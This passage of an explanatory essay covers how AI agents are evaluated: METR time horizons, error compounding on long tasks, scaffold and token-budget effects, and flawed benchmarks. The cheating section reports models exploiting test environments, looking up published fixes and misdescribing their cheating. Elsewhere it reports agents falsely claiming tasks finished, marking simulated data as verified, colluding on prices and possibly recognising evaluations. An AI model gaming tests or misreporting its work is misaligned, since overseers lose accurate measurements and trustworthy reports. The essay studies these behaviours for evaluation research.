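Another commenter on the essay raised a problem that fitting a better curve wouldn't solve. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% on METR's tasks, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. As with the Epoch index, the same progress looks modest on one scale and large on another. The commenter doubted that an engineer who could solve 75% of the tasks would be three times as good as one who could solve 65%.

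Converting accuracy into hours is fair if the extra tasks the better model solves are much longer, and if longer tasks are correspondingly harder. Nguyen and Fithian tested the second condition. They used the results of all 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, then compared this difficulty with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of human time over most of the range, but it hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes.

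A model therefore has to improve much less to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. For six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, allowing for the flat stretch changed the estimates substantially and moved some outside METR's 95% intervals. Across all systems, Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted held-back results better than METR's on all twelve measures they used.

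Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system without reference to hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than their own corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore track the systems' capability quite well, even where its hours are wrong.

Current models passed the 2-to-30-minute stretch long ago, but the longer tasks that METR has now added could contain another like it. If 40-hour tasks were about as difficult for AI as 150-hour tasks, a small improvement would take a model from completing the first to completing the second, and the chart would show nearly two doublings of the time horizon. A stretch where difficulty rises steeply with task length could make fast progress look like no progress. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will continue the pattern of the shorter ones,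 and they recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons. The plot's accuracy would depend on the human times, and in Time Horizon 1.1 most of those for long tasks were estimates.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR has also estimated horizons outside software. It found similar exponential trends there, but the horizons differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in software were 16 hours, a field with a horizon 100 times shorter would be at about ten minutes.

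The measure hardly works in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian report that when METR tried it on questions about videos, the time people needed was only weakly related to whether models succeeded, and METR questioned whether the metric was sound there. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If a model fails two-minute tasks about as often as two-hour ones, researchers can still fit a curve and calculate a horizon, but it is little help in predicting which tasks the model can do.

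Even AI research, which is close to METR's own subject, may be a different domain in this sense. Naam compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with those OpenAI and Google have reported for work inside their own companies. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios don't directly test METR's measurements, because the extrapolated horizons come from Epoch scores. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. But errors in human completion times can't explain gaps this large. METR roughly estimates that correcting them would lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and might raise their 80% horizons, the kind Naam compared, by about 20%.

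## Why do long tasks fail when each step looks easy?

An agent can fail a long task even if it can do every part of it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for a single step.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then

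pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 10 steps 90% of the time, 69 steps 50% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Its success rate falls to *s* after ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where *p* is its accuracy per step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in accuracy can therefore greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. Going from 99% to 99.9% per step adds only 0.9 percentage points to a score on single questions, but it raises the number of steps the agent can complete half the time from 69 to 693.

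People also make mistakes on long jobs, but they catch many of them. If an agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do damage, a step ruins the task with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the chance of completing *n* steps becomes

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

| Step accuracy | Errors repaired | Success over 69 steps | Success over 500 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
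| 99% | none | 50% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 99% | 50% | 71% | 8% | 138 |
| 99% | 90% | 93% | 61% | 693 |
| 95% | 95% | 84% | 29% | 277 |

The agent in the last row makes five times as many mistakes as the one in the first row, yet it lasts four times as long.

### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied the same idea to METR's results. It is hard to say how many steps a task has, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used minutes of human working time instead, and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of them. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample:

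success = 2^(−t/T)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *T*, the half-life, is the agent's 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task has a 25% chance of completing two in a row, so being able to do eight-hour tasks at that rate doesn't give it a sixteen-hour horizon.

Under the half-life formula, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15, which Ord considered close enough given how noisy the data were. For GPT-5, the formula predicts 44 minutes, but METR measured about 25. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the formula predicts only about three times shorter. The formula therefore overestimates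 success rates on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon.

A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce this error even if the risk of failure is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 hours on half of the tasks and 40 minutes on the other half. Its overall success rate is 50% at 2 hours 14 minutes and 80% at just under 28 minutes, which is close to GPT-5's results. Most of the failures on short tasks come from the hard half, and nearly all of the successes on long tasks come from the easy half. The combined success curve therefore drops quickly and then flattens, which makes the agent seem less likely to fail the longer it works.

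Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote, but later changed his mind about the constant risk. A new analysis had fitted METR's results with the Weibull curve,

success = e^(−(t/s)^k)

where *s* sets the time scale and *k* shows how the risk changes. The risk is constant if *k* is 1, falls during a task if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates were around 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that an agent's risk of failure probably does fall as it works.

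That conclusion doesn't follow from the curve, as the mix of easy and hard tasks shows. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like METR's can never rule out a risk that rises within each task. Repeated runs provide a better test. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a two-hour task once, provided that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths. If the risk rises during a task, the two one-hour runs are more likely to both succeed, because neither reaches the riskier second hour.

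Zhao made this comparison with METR's public data and found no clear evidence that the risk falls for any model. In the older of two data sets, the risk appeared to rise for the five leading models, including GPT-5. In the newer set, that finding disappeared when Zhao separated the tasks on which METR had timed people from those with estimated times. A rising risk could mean that errors pile up, or that a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for AI. METR's data can't settle this because they never include the same task at two lengths.

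### Following a plan

Sinha and colleagues tested a model on the same simple task at different lengths. They gave the model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they also gave it a word, and it had to look up the number and add it to a running total. The model only had to carry out instructions, because the words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge.

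Sinha and colleagues first tested seven open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. That corresponds to an accuracy of about 95% per turn. At 99%, it would have taken 69 turns for half the runs to contain a mistake. The first turn was a poor guide partly because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

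Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models did worse than at the start, so the length of the text was partly responsible. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also did worse after one with errors. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

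Self-conditioning can't explain why half the runs had failed by turn 15, because the researchers counted a run as failed from its first mistake and the effect only begins after that. The effect matters more in ordinary work, where an agent has a chance to repair a mistake but may be more likely to make another while trying.

Thinking before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason at length were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Their written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably handle even four words at once without it, but R1, the reasoning version, handled more than 100. The researchers then looked for the largest number of words that each leading model could add up with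 at least 80% accuracy:

| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn | Implied rate of uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Other remedies worked less well. Telling models to check their previous total at every turn helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks soon filled the context, the text a model can take into account. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped very little.

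Today's agents would write a short program to add up the numbers, so we learn little about their arithmetic from the experiment. The experiment matters because much real work consists of small judgements that nobody can hand over to a program. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, and estimated that something like self-conditioning played a part in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. These estimates are rough, because it is often debatable whether a step in such a task was wrong.

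### Newer models and dependent steps

Newer models fail less often at each stage, but long tasks still defeat them. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, built 105 tasks in real software environments. Each has three to six segments, and each segment starts from whatever state the agent left behind in the last one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. Over six segments, this gap of 14 points became a nearly threefold difference, with 47% of Sonnet's runs passing all of them and 16% of GLM's. (The results match *p*⁶, but only because the researchers calculated the averages from the same runs.)

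The number of operations in a task is a bad measure of its length, because an agent can often perform hundreds of them with one script. Huang and colleagues distinguish a task's work from its depth. Work is the number of operations the task needs. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before choosing the next command. They estimated depth by telling agents how many turns they had and finding the smallest limit under which one still passed. In four collections of automatically generated tasks, 94% of the tasks that the main test model solved needed no more than three turns. In two collections that people had written or reviewed, deeper tasks had lower pass rates even after accounting for work, and tasks with a lot of work but little depth were not especially hard. The *n* in pⁿ is therefore better understood as the number of decisions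 that depend on earlier results.

Other tests with dependent stages show similar declines. In simulated physical tasks, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) found that Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate fell from 96% on the shortest version to 26%, 11% and 4% on longer ones. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), which simulates scientific investigations, a stronger model solved most single questions but only 8 of 14 eight-stage campaigns. A reference solver completed 13, so nearly all the campaigns were solvable.

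*ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D scenes in which each event must physically cause the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step scenes was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell much less on longer scenes when it ran in a different scaffold, Codex CLI.

### How errors survive

Agents often have the evidence they need to discover their mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. The error that led to the failure typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In another 19, an agent mentioned the evidence but carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated"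 but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error. An agent that noticed it was in a loop typically changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the loop. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to correct it in only 35 runs. This is because the fault in most of the others was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it.

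The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents repair a mistake and go on to succeed. Claude annotated the runs, and no human checked a subset of its annotations. But among the runs that had a human label for where the error began, Claude's choice was within one step of that label in 59%.

An agent can waste an entire run because it is wrong about what has already happened. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. No single turn looked absurd, because waiting would have been sensible if Alex had received the message, but the agent needed to check whether he had received it.

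Agents can also lose information they need. Discarding text from the context is risky when a later step may depend on it. Shortening the context helped in the running-total experiment, where the latest total contains everything that matters, but it hurt in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), a study of 10,664 runs by nine mostly older models. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% with the full history and by about 50% with a shortened one. *LEAD* (2026) likewise found that dividing a task into isolated steps improved reliability more than cutting the context did. Keeping explicit notes can also help. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a counter that the model wrote out at each step stayed correct.

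In other runs, the agent keeps working but drifts from the goal. *AgentFloor* (2026) gave models tasks of 8 to 12 tool calls, with a limit on steps and a set of rules that applied to every call, and GPT-5 passed only 10%. Some of those failures may reflect poor planning rather than forgotten rules. Wang and colleagues found clearer examples in ten runs where a managing agent gave its team a garbled description of the task or a different task altogether, so the team could follow every instruction and still fail.

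Agents also stop too early. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 technical tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing or nearly completing 48.1% of them, but it typically declared a task finished after seven minutes. The scaffold checked each claim and sent the agent back to work if it was false. On tasks it never solved, GPT-6 Astra made an average of 24 such false claims. In ordinary use, the first would probably have ended the job.

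Across all the models, 92% of the claims came from runs that never passed. This figure overstates how unreliable a single claim is, because a failing agent can make dozens of false claims while a successful agent stops after its first correct claim. Li and colleagues also found that agents rarely ruined work they had already done. The final score was clearly below an earlier one in only 65 of more than 1,100 runs, and 42% of the solutions came after the first hour. Many of the failures were therefore unfinished work, which pⁿ doesn't describe because it assumes that a single mistake is fatal.

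Sometimes a run stops early because of something outside the agent. Wang and colleagues found that a model provider's content filter crashed 26 of 58 runs of one system. In 25 of those 26, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

### A year of selling snacks

Running a vending machine is a useful test of this because each decision is simple but the business goes on for months. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson simulated such a business in *Vending-Bench* (2025). The agent researches products, emails suppliers and checks its bank balance. It also directs a second agent that stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Each action takes simulated time, and the agent can wait until the next day.

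According to a summary by Steel, which runs a leaderboard site for agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on tangents they rarely returned from. These breakdowns had no clear connection to the context filling up, and the agents had external memory, so lack of space doesn't explain them.

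The current version lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. A model's score is its average bank balance at the end of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs, which made the benchmark, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year. Epoch AI says even the top models make only a small fraction of what a skilled person could.

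In August 2026, Andon Labs published results from a version of the simulation in which three models ran competing vending machines on the same street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. These results can't be fairly compared with the $63,000 estimate, which is for a machine without such rivals.

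*AutoVend* (2026) puts one agent in charge of 20 machines that share a warehouse. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a program that follows fixed stocking rules. The program doesn't analyze the market, but it applies the same rules on the last day as on the first.

An agent can end the year with a low bank balance because it set poor prices all year, or because it ran its business well until June and then lost track and forgot to reorder stock. To tell which happened, testers need more than the final balance. They can compare the agent's decisions early and late in the year, and look at its worst run as well as its average.

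### Measuring recovery

To predict success on a long task from step accuracy, testers also need to know how often the agent repairs its errors. They can't work this out from the success rate on whole tasks alone, because that rate depends on the product (1 − p)(1 − r), where p is step accuracy and r is the share of errors the agent repairs. A careful agent that never repairs anything can get the same score as a careless one that repairs nearly everything. Adding a human check after each stage would help the careful agent much more.

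Measuring how often an agent recovers from its errors also takes many steps. An agent with 99% step accuracy makes only about 50 errors in 5,000 steps. If it repairs 45 of them, its true repair rate could plausibly be between 78% and 97%. By the formula above, the task length it can complete half the time would be between about 320 and 2,100 steps.

Testers can get more data by planting errors, as Sinha and colleagues did when they rewrote the models' earlier answers. They can then record separately whether the agent notices each error and whether it corrects everything that depended on it. In the oven report, a tester could change one market figure on the second day and check whether the growth rate and the conclusion are right on Friday. But planted errors may be easier for an agent to spot than its own, since the misunderstanding that caused a mistake can also keep the agent from seeing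 it. Testers therefore also need to track natural errors, in both successful and failed runs.

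## How do test conditions change the result?

An agent can fail a test because it lacks the ability being tested, or because the test conditions prevent it from using that ability. It can also pass without the ability if the scoring program accepts bad work or the agent finds a way around the task. Testers therefore have to check the test before they draw conclusions about the agent.

### Performance and competence

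Psychologists have the same problem with infants, whose poor control of their hands can hide what they know about gravity. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that unsupported objects fall. But when psychologists showed them puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, they stared longer at the floating one, as if it surprised them.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses this case to distinguish what a system knows (competence) from what it does when tested (performance). Changing the test can also give evidence that a difference in performance reflects a difference in competence. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but they may simply have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never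 the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

Firestone describes ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. One is to give the machine human limits. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a program mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers designed the changes to fool a program that viewed the picture through a model of the human retina, the altered cat looked like a dog to people too, at least at a glance. Another is to give people the machine's limits. One program labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the program more often than chance.

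Testers can also adapt the task separately for people and machines. In one comparison, this removed an apparent basic difference in how people and image programs see. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the piece shrinks below a critical size. The programs' accuracy declined gradually on pieces that researchers had selected using tests on people, but it dropped just as sharply as people's on pieces selected using tests on machines.

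None of these adjustments seems to explain why nine image programs stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, even after training on the task. Firestone takes this as evidence of a real difference.

Someone could misuse the distinction to excuse any failure by supposing that some obstacle hid the ability. The excuse is worth taking seriously only if the obstacle is specific and testers can remove it, as they did for the infants and for Nim. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models, where the obvious obstacles are a poor scaffold or prompt, too small a token budget and too few attempts.

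### Scaffolds and prompts

On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold (also called a harness) and 55.4% with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites these results and points out that papers often report differences of 2 to 4 points between models as meaningful progress.

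Running each scaffold only once can't show how much of a gap in scores is luck. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore ran seven models in three scaffolds and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an older programming benchmark, switching scaffolds typically changed 13% of the outcomes, and so did running the same scaffold again. No scaffold was consistently best across the models.

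There were exceptions. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, the scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two. This gap coincided with replies that hit an output limit, which OpenCode did not let the model continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of the others. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared many systems across benchmarks and found that changing the model moved scores over a range 5.2 times as wide as changing the scaffold did.

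These findings are compatible if a scaffold matters most when it fails to provide something the task requires. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games once the scaffold preserved its reasoning between moves. In a study that Liu and Han cite, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. The three scaffolds Liu and Han tested themselves are finished products that all provide the essentials for fixing code.

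The effect of a scaffold also depends on the model and the subject. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that more advanced scaffolds helped weaker models more than stronger ones. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, the model Seed2.1 Pro did better with the scaffold Codex in biology and chemistry but better with Claude Code in physics. Adding a fixed number of points therefore cannot convert a score from one scaffold to another.

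The prompt matters too. In the Princeton study of reliability, one agent became much less accurate when the questions were worded more casually.

### Token budgets

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models, has measured how much a token limit can make a test understate a model's ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model had an 80% time horizon of about 40 minutes on cybersecurity tasks when it could use 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 4 hours when it could use 50 million.

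Tasks that take people longer also tend to take agents more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In one of AISI's tests, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. The limit also affects the measured rate of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend in the best horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. If horizons doubled every eight months at the smaller budget, they would double every five at the larger one.

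AISI still keeps the low token limit in some tests because, it says, models would otherwise succeed so often on the existing tasks that nobody could calculate a horizon. High token budgets are also expensive. AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling added three points, going from 40% to 70% would take ten doublings, or 1,024 times as many tokens.

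Extra tokens do not help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models, the newest of them GPT-5.4, unusually large budgets on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
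| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so it is rough. The two programming benchmarks already had large token budgets, which left less to gain. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, even a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

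### Attempts and feedback

McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit up to 999 answers to each task, and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. One version reported only that an answer had been saved, while the other reported whether it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, answers after the first raised the score by 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with it. On SWE-bench Pro, the gains were 12.7 and 16.0 points.

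Like pass@k, this way of counting assumes that someone can pick out the right answer. When the researchers counted only the first or only the last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A client who ordered the oven report would receive the agent's last draft, even if the third draft was better.

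### Elicitation and the lower bound

Testers who look for the best setup can overestimate a model's success rate if they use the same tasks to choose the setup and to measure the model. Suppose they try ten setups on 50 tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each task with any of them. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 7 points, so the best of the ten scores will average about 61%, which overstates the model's success rate by about 11 points.

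METR avoids this by keeping a small development set separate from the test tasks. It uses this set to choose a scaffold and fix failures caused by the setup rather than the model. After the test, it checks whether the model had enough tokens, since a run that hit the limit may have failed for that reason alone.

Even careful elicitation can only give a lower bound on capability. A system that genuinely succeeds at a task can do it at least sometimes, but one that fails might have succeeded with a different prompt, tool or budget, and testers can't try them all. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple, general methods, so a specialist who tailored a scaffold to one benchmark might get better results from the same models.

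A score that stops rising as the budget grows is evidence that the system has reached its limit, but not proof, because the cause may be a time limit or a scaffold that handles long histories badly. A safety regulator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability therefore needs a margin between the highest measured score and the level that would cause concern. Setting that margin takes judgement, because nobody can measure how much an untried setup would raise the score.

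The lower bound also has to allow for chance, and it holds only if the successes are genuine.

### Faulty tasks and weak checks

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether AI can fix real software. It has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of a problem, and passes if its change satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI published the collection in 2024, after three experts reviewed each task.

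In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that the task description didn't. For example, one set of tests required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description left out. One task's tests covered three bugs, only one of which was in the description. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

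The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model had trouble with them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so scores had almost no room left to improve.

Newer models have scored above 84% anyway. In Liu and Han's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Code passed about 458 of 492 tasks, or 93%, without internet access, so it must have passed at least 40 of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered flawed. It may have inferred the unstated requirements from the surrounding code or memorized them. OpenAI found signs of contamination in every model it probed, and concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

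OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken too. Some of its tests have the opposite fault and accept incomplete fixes. Human reviewers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while an AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but if about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound ones could not have scored much above 70%.

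Faulty checks can distort comparisons even when they treat every model alike. Let *a* be the share of tasks that a model really solves, *f* the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and *g* the share of wrong solutions that they accept. Then

score = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g

Suppose the checks reject 10% of correct solutions (*f*) and accept 20% of wrong ones (*g*). A model that solves 80% of the tasks correctly scores 76%, and one that solves 20% scores 34%. The stronger model's score is too low and the weaker model's is too high, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 42.

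### Cheating

An agent can also pass a sound test by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting flaws in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that tests of agents are especially vulnerable because agents often have flexible tools, such as code execution or internet access. When Liu and Han gave the DeepSeek and Qwen models web access in early runs, the models looked up the published fix in 71% of trials. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the access.

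METR (2026) ran into the problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its usual scaffold, and the result depended almost entirely on how it scored those runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
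| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and none of the three ways of handling the cheating runs is neutral. Counting them as failures gives the model no credit for tasks it could have solved honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

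Cheating especially inflates results on long tasks, where METR already has the least data. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a METR report from May 2026 found that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. If a scoring program gave a success rate of 50% on such tasks, the true rate would be at most 42%.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all the models it checked tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder, the rates for the five models ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates include failed attempts, and the automatic monitor may have missed other attempts. AISI also reviews its test records by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results.

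Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. When AISI asked models what they had done, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter more than capability alone.

Test conditions also affect how often models cheat. METR believes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can raise or lower the rate of cheating. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to get around the error that it set off a security alert. An agent can't succeed honestly at an impossible task, so faulty tasks may cause some of the cheating that testers attribute to the model.

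Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models could tell an evaluation from real use.

### What a test report must state

To interpret a coding agent's score of 72%, a reader needs to know the versions of the model, the scaffold and the benchmark, along with the prompt, the tools and the limits on tokens and time. The reader also needs to know how many attempts the agent had, which one counted, whether it received feedback, and whether the testers tuned the setup on the same tasks.

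McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores over a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. A consultancy could then look up the score at a budget it can afford, and a regulator could see whether the score was still rising at the highest budget tested. Liu and Han recommend reporting any difference between scaffolds alongside the difference between two runs of the same setup. They calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

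Readers also need to know how many tasks the testers found faulty, how they looked for cheating, and how the score would change if they treated suspicious runs differently. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives scores for three ways of treating those runs. It also says that OpenAI provided access to the model and had to approve the text before publication, though according to METR the review did not change its conclusions.

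## How well do test scores predict results in real work?

A model with higher test scores usually does better at real work too, but the scores poorly predict how much of that work it will finish acceptably. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave tasks from its own office to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capability index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

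### A trial on Epoch AI's own work

The trial grew out of Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which the researcher Anson Ho had AI agents try some of his regular work tasks, and they failed them all. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger round from October, a month before the latest one.

That round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*). Each of the six models had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model worked without human help and had one attempt at each task.

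Epoch AI scored the results against rubrics, which list what it would expect of an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

A score of 65% doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work. Epoch AI would have rejected every result or sent it back for changes, and the rubric items a model satisfies may be the easier ones. A report on Polish ovens could have the right length, a clear summary and a source for every figure, but still use two definitions of the market. It would satisfy most of a rubric, but the consultancy couldn't send it to the client.

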